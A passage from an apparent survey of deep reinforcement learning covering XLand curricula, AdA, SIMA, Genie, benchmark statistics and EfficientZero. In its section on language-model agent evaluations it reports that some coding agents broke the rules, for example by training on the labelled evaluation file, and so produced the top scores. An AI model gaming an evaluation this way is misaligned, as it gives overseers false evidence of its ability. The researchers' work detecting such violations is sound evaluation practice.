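The agents needed an enormous amount of experience to gain this ability. According to DeepMind, each agent of the final generation trained for 200 billion steps, on 3.4 million tasks drawn from about 700,000 games and 4,000 worlds. At 7.5 steps a second, that is roughly 845 years of play, not counting the earlier generations. The "thirty minutes" of further training refers to computing time. The 100 million steps taken in that time correspond to about 154 days of play on a single task, far more than a person would need to learn to lead a follower across a room.

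### Other automatic curricula

An automatic curriculum adjusts the training tasks to the learner, and XLand's three tests were one of several methods in use. PAIRED, from 2020, trains two agents, a protagonist and an antagonist, on generated levels. It seeks levels with a large regret, which is the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average score. The regret is 0 if a level is impossible and both agents score 0, or if both always score 10. If the antagonist reaches 10 and the protagonist averages 2, the regret is 8, and the level must be solvable because the antagonist has solved it. The method needs a capable antagonist, because if neither agent can solve a level yet, its regret is 0, just as it would be if the level were impossible.

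Prioritized Level Replay needs only one agent. It keeps a record of the levels played and returns more often to those where the agent's value estimates were recently most wrong. This error is the bracketed term in the Q-learning rule. A large error suggests that the agent still has something to learn on that level. But errors also stay large when a level's outcome is random, as with the noisy TV, so such a level could keep its priority long after the agent has learned all it can.

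XLand used fixed limits, whereas these methods use rankings. The limits require no second agent and rule out impossible tasks directly, but someone has to choose them, so Stooke and colleagues needed population-based training to adjust them.

### AdA: learning during the task

The 2021 agent had to succeed with what it already knew or train for another 100 million steps. Prior knowledge isn't enough for some tasks, because the player has to discover the rules by trying things out. DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team trained an agent called AdA for such tasks in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023).

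The "production rules" added to XLand determine what happens when certain objects meet. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube appear. The game can hide some or all of its rules from the agent. If the goal is to hold a purple cube and none exists, the agent has to find out which objects produce one, and a wrong combination may destroy an object it needs.

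AdA gets several attempts at each task, lasting 10 to 40 seconds each. The world resets between attempts, but the agent keeps its memory. It might discover the right pair by trial and error in the first attempt, then bring them together immediately in the second. Its network's weights stay fixed throughout. The agent was trained by reinforcement learning, with up to six attempts at each task and rewards for its results across them, so it learned to explore early and then use what it had found. This is called meta-reinforcement learning. Rapid Motor Adaptation relied on a similar idea, but AdA also had to choose its own experiments.

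This requires a good memory. A standard recurrent network could not adapt in these tasks, but a transformer with access to earlier attempts did. The team also improved the curriculum. Their version of Prioritized Level Replay trains the agent only on tasks from a fixed-size archive, ranked by an estimate of the agent's regret. A newly sampled task replaces the lowest-ranked task in the archive if it scores higher. Because AdA was supposed to improve over several attempts, the ranking uses only the last attempt, so that a task does not count as hard merely because its rules are hidden at first.

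On hand-written tasks that were absent from training, AdA adapted within minutes, about as fast as trained human players. This is a much stronger result than the half hour of computing in 2021, because AdA's minutes are time spent playing. Learning to adapt this way still took a vast amount of experience, and distillation from an earlier agent alone took the first 4 billion steps. The rules of the hand-written tasks also belonged to the family that XLand generates.

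### SIMA: games made by other people

DeepMind's later SIMA agents moved beyond that family to commercial video games, each with its own graphics and physics. They play by looking at the screen and operating a virtual keyboard and mouse, and they take instructions in ordinary language. The second version appeared in November 2025, and *SIMA 2* (Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a generalist agent for virtual worlds. MPost's *Google DeepMind Unveils SIMA 2* (2025) reports that it performs about twice as well as the first SIMA and can carry out instructions in games it has never played, such as the Viking survival game ASKA.

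The XLand agents started from nothing, whereas SIMA 2 is built on Gemini, Google's language model, and first learned from recordings of human players. Much of its generality therefore probably comes from what Gemini had already learned about objects and instructions. SIMA 2 then learns by trial and error. In a new game, it can practise on its own while Gemini scores the results, and its recorded experience helps to train the next version. XLand could calculate every reward exactly from the positions of objects. A commercial game gives no such signal for "find a campfire", so the reward has to come from another model's scores, which can be wrong.

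In NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, Julian Togelius, who studies AI and games at New York University, called SIMA 2 an interesting result. He said that earlier attempts to train one system on multiple games had not succeeded, and that playing in real time from the picture alone is "hard mode". He was open-minded about using it for robots, but described the real world as both harder and easier than video games.

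### Genie: generated worlds

Commercial games are varied but limited in number. DeepMind's Genie models are meant to remove that limit by generating playable worlds from a picture or a written description. Agents such as Dreamer learn a world model of the environment they act in, whereas a Genie model learns from large amounts of video and can produce environments that nobody has built. It generates each frame from the previous frames and the player's actions, so it needs no programmed physics.

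The first Genie made only two-dimensional worlds. Genie 2, released in December 2024, made three-dimensional ones, but most of the examples lasted 10 to 20 seconds, according to Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 2 can generate interactive 3D worlds* (2024). DeepMind said at the time that a shortage of rich and varied training environments had held back general agents, which was also why it had built XLand. Genie 3 followed in August 2025. Its developers, quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), said that errors tend to accumulate when a model generates a world frame by frame, and that Genie 3 could retain a place's appearance for about a minute. SIMA 2 could follow instructions in these worlds and, according to MPost, improve by practising in them.

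DeepMind announced Genie 4 on 27 October 2026. It adds sound and lets a user change the weather or add a person while the world is running. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model that can simulate humans* reports that scenes stay consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as in Genie 3. That is as long as an XLand episode but far too short for a game of NetHack or most household chores. In an experiment described in The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio*, the language model Gemini 4 Argon broke robot tasks into steps, and Genie 4 simulated those steps so the plan could be rehearsed before a real robot tried it. DeepMind also says such worlds could train agents like SIMA.

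As with the walking robots, the value of this training depends on how closely the simulation matches reality, and a simulation can look convincing without being accurate. TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* points out that details drift and objects can change or vanish abruptly. In XLand, by contrast, cubes stayed where the agent put them and rewards were always correct, but there was only one kind of world.

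## August 2021: how far benchmark scores can be trusted

Training the same agent twice on the same game usually gives two different scores. The network starts from different random weights, the agent tries different actions early on, and even the GPU adds randomness. A fair comparison therefore needs several training runs of each agent. On Atari, five runs on each of 50 or more games, at 200 million frames per run, as used for DQN, take over 1,000 days of GPU time. Most papers of the time compared averages or medians from three to ten runs, and many did not show how much these might change if someone repeated the runs.

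*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) measured how much this mattered. It won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

### One hundred runs of five agents

Agarwal and colleagues chose five agents designed for Atari 100k: DER (the version of Rainbow that other researchers had retuned for small amounts of data), OTR, DrQ, CURL and SPR. They trained each agent 100 times on each of the 26 games. Additional checks brought the total to 18,200 runs, which took between 2,400 and 3,600 days of GPU time. Agarwal and colleagues then repeatedly drew small sets of runs from the 100, as if each set came from a separate paper, and looked at how much the results differed.

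The usual measure on Atari 100k was the median over games. Researchers averaged the runs for each game, then took the middle of the 26 averages. With few runs, these medians were noisy enough to put agents in the wrong order. Published scores placed OTR above DER, for example, but the larger sample suggested that DER may be the better agent. With five runs each, the 95% confidence interval for SPR's lead over DrQ went from −0.09 to 0.18 in human-normalised score, so SPR might have been behind. (A method for computing 95% intervals should produce ones that contain the true value in 95% of repeated experiments.)

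The medians were also biased, meaning they were wrong even on average. Suppose an agent plays three games, and each run scores 1 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise. Its true average is 0.25 in every game, so the true median is 0.25. With one run per game, the median is 1 if at least two of the three runs succeed, which happens about 16% of the time, and 0 otherwise, so the expected median is about 0.16. For SPR, the expected median with 5 runs differed from the one with 100 runs by 0.03, more than a third of SPR's average lead over a version of DrQ. The bias differs in size and direction between agents, so it doesn't cancel out in a comparison.

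Agarwal and colleagues estimated that medians on Atari 100k require 50 to 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 that many researchers believed were enough. In one test, they compared SPR with an imaginary agent whose scores were higher by a fixed percentage. Detecting a 25% improvement took 25 runs, and detecting a 10% improvement took 100.

### Scoring rules that inflated results

Some of the claimed progress came from changes in how researchers calculated the score. The standard method is to test an agent at the end of training. For CURL, researchers instead tested the agent ten times during training and reported the highest result. If each test is equally likely to score 0.8 or 1.2, the average score is 1, but the best of ten tests is 1.2 about 99.9% of the time.

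Agarwal and colleagues applied CURL's scoring rule to DER and obtained scores far above those published for CURL. The published comparison had put CURL ahead, but when both agents were scored by the same rule, the evidence strongly favoured DER. The paper on another agent, SUNRISE, reported the best of eight combinations of settings separately for each game. When Agarwal and colleagues did the same with DER, varying a setting that had no effect, much of SUNRISE's advantage disappeared.

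An engineer may well train several agents and keep the best, which is one defence of taking the maximum. Agarwal and colleagues reply that training ten agents and keeping the best is a different algorithm from training one. Its results also vary randomly, so measuring it requires repeating the whole procedure, and the older agent would have to get ten training runs too.

### The interquartile mean and the optimality gap

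Since few laboratories could do 100 runs, Agarwal and colleagues looked for summary statistics that are more reliable with only a few runs. They mainly recommended the interquartile mean (IQM), which is the average of the pooled scores from all games and runs after the lowest and highest quarters are dropped.

The eight scores 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 1.2, 1.5 and 14 have a mean of 2.25, which is higher than seven of them. The median is 0.5, halfway between 0.4 and 0.6. The interquartile mean (IQM) is 0.6, the average of the middle four scores (0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.2).

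They also proposed the optimality gap, the average shortfall from a target score, usually the human score of 1:

gap = average of max(1 − x, 0)

Scores above 1 count as no shortfall, as in the capped averages reported for Agent57. A lower gap is better. The four measures react differently when some of the example scores change:

| Measure | Original scores | 14 becomes 140 | 0.1 and 0.2 become 0 | 0 and 0.1 become 0.2 |
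|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.25 | 18.00 | 2.21 | 2.29 |
| Median | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| IQM | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Optimality gap | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.43 |

The IQM resists outliers almost as well as the median but uses half the scores, so it varies less from one set of runs to another. It also has much less bias. For SPR, going from 3 runs to 100 changed the expected median by 0.05 and the expected IQM by 0.006.

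The last column shows the IQM's main weakness. An agent can fail completely on the hardest games, or start to make progress on them, without its IQM changing. A near-zero score on Private Eye, for example, drops out of the calculation. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that no single measure is sufficient, and suggest also reporting the mean of the bottom quarter, which is 0.05 in the example. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends adding worst-case measures when safety is at stake.

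### Bootstrap intervals and performance profiles

Any of these summaries should come with a confidence interval. The stratified bootstrap estimates one from the existing runs:

1. For each game, draw as many scores as there were runs, at random and with replacement. Scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 might become 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8.
2. Calculate the IQM, or another summary, from the new scores for all the games together.
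3. Repeat this many times (Agarwal and colleagues used 50,000) and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

"Stratified" means that each game keeps its own scores and number of runs. Resampling can't add outcomes that the original runs missed. If an agent fails in 10% of runs, a set of three runs will include no failure 73% of the time. In tests with DER, the intervals were about right with ten runs but too narrow with three.

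A performance profile shows all the scores instead of reducing them to one number. For M games and N runs of each, it plots the share of scores above every threshold τ:

F(τ) = (number of scores above τ) / (M × N)

In the example, F(0) is 7/8, F(1) is 3/8 and F(2) is 1/8. The complete failure and the outlier are both visible. If one agent's curve lies above another's everywhere, the first agent is better by any of these measures, but on large benchmarks the curves usually cross.

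Agarwal and colleagues applied these tools to published results on other benchmarks. On a set of simulated control tasks, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they had supposedly improved on. For Procgen, the team calculated the chance that a run of the newer algorithm beats a run of the older one on a randomly chosen game. This chance was only 50% to 70% for several claimed improvements, and 40% to 50% for one.

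### Adoption, and the dispute over how many runs are enough

Researchers adopted the new statistics more readily than they added runs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* teaches the method, and Agarwal and colleagues released free software for the calculations. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports IQMs with bootstrap intervals and uses nine runs, up from three. But *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) draws its 50,000 resamples from three runs per Atari game, the number for which Agarwal and colleagues had found the intervals too narrow.

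Even ten runs may be too few. In *Position*, Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) examined eight algorithms on 14 tasks small enough to allow about 334,000 runs of each algorithm on each task. They concluded that nobody should rely on bootstrap intervals from fewer than 100 runs per task, and that identifying the best algorithm can take hundreds or thousands. Their test was stricter than that of Agarwal and colleagues because the intervals for all eight algorithms had to be correct at once. They also averaged over all scores to include the worst results.

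*CRAX* (2026) illustrates how uncertain scores from a few runs can be in simulated robot tasks. On average, the 95% interval was about ±90% of the mean score with two runs, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. In two of the eight tasks, the first three runs happened to have similar scores, so the interval was narrower than with 20 runs.

A narrow confidence interval can also make an agent seem more reliable than it is. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that the interval shows how precisely researchers know the average, not how much individual trained agents differ. Someone who intends to use one trained agent needs to know how large those differences are.

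Jordan and colleagues proposed relying less on rankings and more on controlled experiments that explain why an algorithm works. These experiments often need less computation. They surveyed papers from NeurIPS 2022 and found that, among those with experiments, 91% ranked algorithms on benchmarks and 35% included a controlled experiment of this kind.

### Settings, games and unreported computing

More runs don't fix an unfair comparison, and tuning often makes comparisons unfair. In *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning*, Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024) trained DER and a version of DrQ about 108,000 times while varying 12 kinds of settings. The best settings were often the same for both agents. But most of the settings that were best on Atari 100k were no longer best after 40 million frames, and the best settings for one game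 could be the worst for another. An agent tuned for a benchmark therefore has an advantage over one tuned for something else, and a confidence interval doesn't show that advantage. Omi and colleagues saw the same dependence on settings in offline learning.

One remedy is to require each algorithm to use the same settings on every task. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) selects the settings with the best average score across tasks, then tests them with many new runs. In its first example, this left the ranking of algorithms unchanged but showed that some could fail badly on individual tasks.

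The choice of games also affects the results. Castro, who had worked on the 2021 study, later compared DQN with Rainbow on different subsets of Atari games, using IQMs and bootstrap intervals. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) reports that the ranking could change dramatically with the subset. Small differences in the rules also had large effects. For example, two popular software libraries end an episode when the player loses a life, while two others wait until the game is over. Castro recommends tuning on one set of games, testing on another, and analysing each game separately instead of relying on an aggregate.

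Researchers often test on a subset of the Atari games because they lack the compute to run all 57. According to *Atari-5* (2022), only one of 17 algorithms with listed results on all 57 games came from outside Google and DeepMind. The paper proposes a set of five games whose scores closely predict the median over all 57, using less than a tenth of the compute. This makes the choice of games less arbitrary, but the set has the same weaknesses as the median it predicts.

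Readers also rarely learn how much computing went into a result. Figures for the final runs leave out the failed experiments and the search for good settings, so a method may look better only because its inventors used more computing to tune it. Some conferences now ask about this. *DyJR* (2026), on a method for training language models, gives the hardware and the approximate computing used per run, but answers "No" to the checklist question on computing resources because it has no total that includes pilots and failed runs.

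### The same faults in tests of language-model agents

Many evaluations of agents built on language models use even fewer runs than the Atari papers did. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) found that most papers report only one run per task. They ran several coding agents ten times on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified, 60,000 attempts in total. Each agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, so a claimed improvement of two or three points could be luck. Setting the model to always choose its most probable output did not remove the variation.

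These averages cover so many tasks that they are far steadier than most reinforcement learning scores. A gain of ten points would be hard to explain by chance, but small gains are harder to confirm. By their calculation, detecting a two-point difference takes about 9 runs and a one-point difference about 36, because halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed. An agent can also behave unreliably even when its average is stable. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on a typical attempt and 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times.

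The scores of a language-model agent trained with reinforcement learning also vary between training runs. An early draft of *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) reported no successes in 14 attempts after one training update. Across five random seeds, the success rate after the same update ranged from 0 to 0.86.

On a single task, random variation between runs can be greater than the differences between agents. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked coding agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays. They tested six pairings of agent and model 52 times each. Comparisons based on three runs favoured the weaker pairing between 28% and 44% of the time, and a reliable comparison would have needed roughly 39 to 113 runs of each pairing.

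Picking the best of three attempts improved the program a user would receive. Using the maximum is legitimate here because the agents' programs were chosen on one set of flights and scored on another. Comparing one agent's best attempt with another's typical attempt, however, is misleading. Records for a single game of NetHack can mislead in a similar way, because playing more games raises the expected best score.

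A confidence interval also can't make two incompatible measures of success comparable, as *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes. GPT-6 Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3, for example, came from different setups around the same model.

Finally, a high score may come from breaking the rules. In 10 of the 312 runs in the flight-delay experiment, the agent's program used data in a forbidden way, such as training on the labelled evaluation file. These runs produced the seven highest scores. Removing all ten lowered the best score from 0.829 to 0.770 but hardly changed the differences between the pairings' averages. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found the violations by tracing how every submitted program used its data and reading the code that the traces flagged.

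## October 2021: human Atari scores after two hours of play

*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced EfficientZero, the first agent to pass the human tester in both mean and median score over the 26 games of Atari 100k after two hours of play on each. It more than doubled the best earlier result. Two months before, Agarwal and colleagues had shown how noisy scores on this benchmark were.

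Ye and colleagues wanted agents that could learn where experience is hard to collect, as in robotics or healthcare. AlphaZero played 21 million games in training, which they calculated would take a professional 11,500 years at five games a day. Their agent is MuZero with three changes. The most important change closely resembles an idea from SPR, the previous leader on the benchmark.

### MuZero's networks and tree search

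MuZero searches inside a learned model, using a representation network H, a dynamics network G and a prediction network F. With o for the recent screens, s for the hidden state, p for the policy and v for the value, they compute:

sₜ = H(oₜ)

(rₜ, ŝₜ₊₁) = G(sₜ, aₜ)

(pₜ, vₜ) = F(sₜ)

The hat on ŝ marks a state that the model has predicted, as opposed to one computed from a real screen.

Before each move, the agent runs a tree search, which in EfficientZero consists of 50 simulations. Each simulation starts from the present state and repeatedly takes the action with the highest

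Q(s, a) + c p(a) √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

N(s) is the number of simulations that have continued from this state, N(s, a) is the number of those that took action a, and c is about 1.25. Q is the average value found so far after that action. The second term is larger for actions to which the policy network gives a high probability and which the search has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a new state, the networks evaluate it, and the agent updates the averages along the path.

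Suppose the policy network gives action A a probability of 0.7 and action B 0.3, but the search keeps estimating A's value at 0.2 and B's at 0.8. Of the 50 simulations, 9 will then try A and 41 will try B. The search therefore gives B a probability of 0.82, and the policy network is trained to match it. The next search starts from this better policy and can improve on it again. This depends on the model's accuracy, because if its predictions are wrong, the policy learns the search's mistakes.

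The networks learn together by minimising

L(uₜ, rₜ) + λ₁L(πₜ, pₜ) + λ₂L(zₜ, vₜ)

The three terms compare the predicted reward with the actual reward u, the policy with the search's recommendation π, and the value with a target z. The target adds up the next k recorded rewards and the estimated value of the state that follows them:

zₜ = uₜ + γuₜ₊₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹uₜ₊ₖ₋₁ + γᵏvₜ₊ₖ

Ye and colleagues started from the variant of MuZero that reruns its search on stored games to get new policy targets from old positions. This variant reached a median of only 22.7% of the human score after two hours of play.

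### The consistency loss

These three targets give MuZero's model little to learn from. A reward is a single number and is often zero, and the policy and value targets are unreliable early in training. With little data, the targets aren't enough to teach the dynamics network what an action does.

But the next screen provides a much richer target. After an action, the representation network computes the true next hidden state sₜ₊₁ from the new screen, and the dynamics network's prediction ŝₜ₊₁ should agree with it. EfficientZero therefore adds a term to the loss:

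L_similarity = −cos(g(sₜ₊₁), h(g(ŝₜ₊₁)))

Here g and h are small extra networks, and the loss compares two lists of 1,024 numbers. The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The agent applies this loss to predictions up to five steps ahead.

One reader on the forum LessWrong asked why the network doesn't make every hidden state identical, which would make prediction trivial. One reason is that the other three losses require hidden states that distinguish good positions from bad ones. The method also treats g(sₜ₊₁) as a fixed target, so training moves the prediction towards the real state and not the reverse. Ye and colleagues took this technique from SimSiam, a method for learning from unlabelled images.

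SPR ("self-predictive representations") had already added a task to a version of Rainbow, training the agent to predict its own later hidden states. The agent still chose actions by their estimated values, without planning. EfficientZero also uses such predictions to search.

To see what the consistency loss changed, Ye and colleagues trained a separate network to turn the agent's hidden states back into screens. The network could reconstruct the current screen whether or not the agent had been trained with the loss, but it produced recognisable screens from predicted states only when the agent had been trained with it.

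It is less obvious why learning to predict the next hidden state should improve the scores. A hidden state that predicts the next one may contain details irrelevant to the game, and one researcher, in a long explanation of EfficientZero, was puzzled that these didn't waste the network's capacity. Another replied that a network trained on only two hours of play has capacity to spare and tends to overfit, which the extra task helps to prevent. If so, the benefit should shrink as data grows, and the task might even lower the scores at 200 million frames.

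### Value prefixes and stale targets

The second change concerns the timing of rewards. In Pong, it is easy to see that a player who stays still will miss the ball, but hard to tell in which frame the point will be lost. Suppose the point will be lost within five steps, with each step equally likely. The best prediction for any one step is −0.2, which is always wrong because the actual reward is 0 or −1, but the total over the five steps is certain to be −1.

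MuZero predicts each reward separately, so its errors add up as the search looks further ahead. EfficientZero predicts the sum directly:

rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₜ₊ₖ₋₁ ≈ f(sₜ, ŝₜ₊₁, …, ŝₜ₊ₖ₋₁)

Ye and colleagues call this sum the value prefix, because the search adds it to the value of the state at the end of the path. The function f is a recurrent network that reads the predicted states in order. In a comparison on 100,000 recorded steps of Pong, predicting individual rewards gave a lower error on the training data, but predicting the value prefix gave a much lower error on data held back for testing.

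The third change corrects outdated value targets. An early walk in the column of cells might start in cell 3, go up twice and leave at the top. Its rewards are all 0, so a target built from the whole walk gives cell 3 a value of 0, even though the trained agent would go down and collect 1. A target that adds the first reward to the discounted current value of cell 2 is 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which is much closer to 1.

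EfficientZero therefore uses fewer recorded rewards when the recording is older:

zₜ = uₜ + γuₜ₊₁ + … + γˡ⁻¹uₜ₊ₗ₋₁ + γˡνₜ₊ₗ

The number of rewards, l, starts at 5 and falls by one for every 30,000 training steps since the agent recorded the game, to a minimum of 1. A recording that is 70,000 steps old contributes three rewards. The last term, ν, is the value found by a new tree search from that point with the current networks. This roughly doubles the computation needed to reprocess old games. In one test on the driving game Up N Down, it reduced the average error of the value targets from 0.657 to 0.569.

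### The scores

In the first version of their paper, Ye and colleagues reported a mean of 190.4% of the human score and a median of 116.0%. They later revised these to 194.3% and 109.0%, but the text of the revised version still repeats the older figures in places.

| Agent | Frames per game | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe | 400,000 | 44.3% | 14.4% |
| MuZero | 400,000 | 56.2% | 22.7% |
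| SPR | 400,000 | 70.4% | 41.5% |
| EfficientZero (first version) | 400,000 | 190.4% | 116.0% |
| EfficientZero (revised) | 400,000 | 194.3% | 109.0% |
| DQN | 200 million | 220% | 95.9% |

DQN needed 500 times as much data as EfficientZero to reach similar averages. That ratio reflects six years of progress by the whole field, since SPR and other agents had already reduced the amount of data needed. A better comparison would be how much play MuZero needs to match EfficientZero. One forum reader estimated about four times as much, assuming that MuZero's score keeps rising in proportion to its data. This is only a guess, because Atari scores often level off.

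Ye and colleagues also removed the three changes one at a time:

| Version | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Full EfficientZero | 194.3% | 109.0% |
| Without the correction of stale targets | 147.5% | 83.6% |
| Without the value prefix | 148.2% | 55.2% |
| Without the consistency loss | 88.1% | 34.0% |

Removing any one of the changes lowered the median score below the human level. Removing the consistency loss lowered it most, to below SPR's median. This is good evidence that MuZero's main weakness with little data was an undertrained model. The results for individual games are less clear. In Road Runner, every removal cut the score sharply, from 17,751 to below 10,000, but removing the value prefix raised the score in Crazy Climber.

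The averages combine very different results. In Breakout, random play scores 1.7, the human 30.5 and EfficientZero 414.1, so its human-normalised score is

(414.1 − 1.7) / (30.5 − 1.7) = 14.3

In Private Eye, where random play scores 24.9 and the human 69,571.3, it scored 96.7:

(96.7 − 24.9) / (69,571.3 − 24.9) = 0.001

Without Breakout, the mean falls from 1.94 to about 1.45. EfficientZero beat the human in 14 of the 26 games. In six of the other twelve, it scored less than a tenth of the human level. With each game's score capped at 1, as in the averages reported for Agent57, the mean is about 0.63. SPR, despite its much lower averages, scored higher than EfficientZero in nine games.

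The median of the 26 scores is halfway between the 13th and the 14th, which here are Qbert at 1.02 and Pong at 1.16. Nearly all of the median's drop from 116.0% to 109.0% came from a lower Qbert score. That score is uncertain, because the revised paper's appendix lists three Qbert runs whose average is higher than the figure in the main table. Using the appendix average would raise the median to about 112%.

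EfficientZero also did well at three simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole, after 100,000 steps on each. It learned from images, but in two of the tasks it clearly outscored an actor-critic agent that received the exact positions and speeds, and in the third it came close. Its tree search needs a list of separate actions, so Ye and colleagues divided the range of each motor into five settings. This works for one or two motors, but an arm with seven would have 5⁷, or 78,125, combinations at every step.

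### Was this human-level sample efficiency?

Like the agent, the human testers had about two hours of practice on each game. Many readers concluded that the agent had matched or exceeded human sample efficiency, but how far that is true depends on what the comparison leaves out.

Like DQN, EfficientZero starts every game with a new, untrained network, whereas a person who has played one game with a bat and ball learns the next more quickly. EfficientZero learned the 26 games separately, so its result does not show that a single agent could learn many games efficiently.

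The benchmark also excludes the games where rewards are hardest to find. The consistency loss helps an agent predict what its actions do, but gives it no reason to explore. EfficientZero would probably fail at Montezuma's Revenge, as its score in Private Eye also suggests. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road, it scored 21.8 in all three runs and in every version with one of its changes removed, which suggests that it never moved beyond one simple strategy.

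Three runs per game are also too few to make the revised paper's bootstrap intervals reliable. In Asterix, the runs scored 18,422, 43,220 and 15,031. Noise could easily move the median to the other side of 100%, but it is very unlikely to explain the lead over SPR, whose median was 41.5%.

Computation is another difference. Training consisted of 120,000 updates, each using 256 stored positions, so the agent reused every recorded step about 300 times on average. It reran the search for nearly all of those positions, with 50 simulations each. By this count, the agent simulated at least 1.5 billion steps in addition to its 100,000 real ones, about 100 times as many as SimPLe simulated. In the forum thread *Misc questions about EfficientZero*, one participant compared the network's size to an insect's brain and called the amount of planning superhuman.

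Training EfficientZero took seven hours on four GPUs, which is little by the standards of deep reinforcement learning. Using more computation to learn from less play makes sense where real experience is scarce and computers are cheap. But EfficientZero learned from its two hours of play very differently from a person, who does not replay each moment hundreds of times while considering 50 continuations.

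The human testers had an advantage that the benchmark doesn't count. They had spent their lives among objects that fall, bounce and block the way, and they could recognise a ladder or a key. EfficientZero started with no knowledge, not even that the screen showed objects, and still matched the testers in about half of the games. People who defend the comparison therefore argue that counting the testers' earlier experience would make the agent look even more efficient.

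That reply is fair for the games EfficientZero mastered. Most of them give frequent rewards for quick reactions, and prior knowledge helps little in deciding where to move a bat. In Private Eye, a player has to search a city for clues and return stolen goods, so it helps to know what a detective does. The testers' advantage is largest in games like this, and EfficientZero did worst there. "Human-level sample efficiency" therefore reasonably describes its results in the 14 games where it won, but not its learning in general.

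### How readers changed their forecasts

The paper caused more excitement on forums about AI risk than Atari results usually do. Some readers had seen deep learning's need for enormous amounts of data as one of the best arguments that it would not lead to human-level AI on its own. A small academic team had now greatly reduced that need with modest hardware and three fairly simple ideas. These readers now expected advanced AI sooner.

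One reader made a rough calculation about tasks that take people years to complete. Two hours of Atari contain about 1,000 seven-second clips. If an agent also needed 1,000 examples of a task that takes 20,000 hours, it would need 20 million hours of experience, 10 million times as much as EfficientZero had. The reader expected a large project in 2030 to be able to train on that much. Others objected that an agent playing Breakout finds out within seconds whether it did well, whereas a researcher's finished paper doesn't record the thinking that led to it.

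Readers also disagreed about whether EfficientZero was a sudden leap. One argued that such a large jump, in a method central to AI research, contradicted the view that AI would advance gradually. A defender of that view answered that few people had been working on the benchmark, and that combining SPR's predictions with MuZero's search was a fairly obvious step. He guessed roughly that the amount of data needed had fallen by factors of four, two and four in successive years. He expected big surprises mainly in neglected areas, and fewer of them as the money at stake grew.

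Daniel Kokotajlo, who started the thread *Misc questions about EfficientZero*, guessed that a scaled-up EfficientZero could eventually reach superintelligence. He added that the same was probably true of many designs and meant little in practice, since nobody has a computer the size of a galaxy. According to another answer in the thread, the computation needed would grow fast because a rough model of the real world might have to be 100 million times as large as a model of one Atari game, and the agent would have to run it for every step of every simulation. People avoid this by planning in large units, such as "go to the shop", without considering each movement of their legs.

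### How the forecasts look in 2026

Progress on the benchmark was slower than some had predicted. One writer, who had explained EfficientZero at length, expected data efficiency to improve by at least 25% after about six months and by at least 100% within two years. A little over a year later, EfficientZero still had the highest scores, and the writer conceded that the six-month forecast was wrong. In *Bigger, Better, Faster*, Schwarzer, Obando Ceron and colleagues (2023) then reached superhuman scores by scaling up a value-based agent, and EfficientZero V2 later developed the planning approach further. The 2023 result weakened the claim, common in 2021, that model-based agents were far outperforming model-free ones.

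The same writer was right that researchers would turn from learning single games quickly to training agents on many tasks, but most readers did not foresee how that would happen. One reader had called the field's interest in language models a distraction that delayed general AI, and expected rapid progress once researchers returned to reinforcement learning. But by 2026, language models had finished Minecraft and solved nearly all of the puzzle games in ARC-AGI-3, and much of SIMA 2's versatility came from Gemini. Reinforcement learning contributed to these systems by further training networks that had already learned a great deal.

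The readers who moved their forecasts earlier were therefore right to expect fast progress, though largely for the wrong reason. AI became far more capable without an agent that learns everything from scratch with little data. The human testers' prior knowledge made the comparison seem unfair in 2021, but developers were later able to give machines prior knowledge too.

The essay *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* still lists data efficiency among the obstacles to human-level AI, along with problems such as hierarchical planning and continual learning, and says language models have made no progress on any of them. That claim is hard to reconcile with GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3. It is more persuasive if data efficiency includes the data a system was trained on beforehand, because a language model reads far more text before its first game than a person could in a lifetime.

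## 2021 onward: other ways to learn from less data

EfficientZero used its learned model to look ahead before each move. Some researchers instead let the agent practise inside a world model, as SimPLe had done, but with much better models. Others used no world model and trained the agent's value network many more times on each real step. By 2023, an agent without a world model had matched EfficientZero on Atari 100k, and tests in 2026 raised doubts about how much accurate prediction contributed to the world-model agents' performance.

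### DreamerV2's imagined games

The Dreamer agents predict a compact code for each video frame, which is much faster than predicting the whole frame, as SimPLe did. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, 2021) described DreamerV2, whose encoder turns each screen into 32 variables with 32 possible values each. That allows about 10⁴⁸ different codes, and the network learns what the values mean during training.

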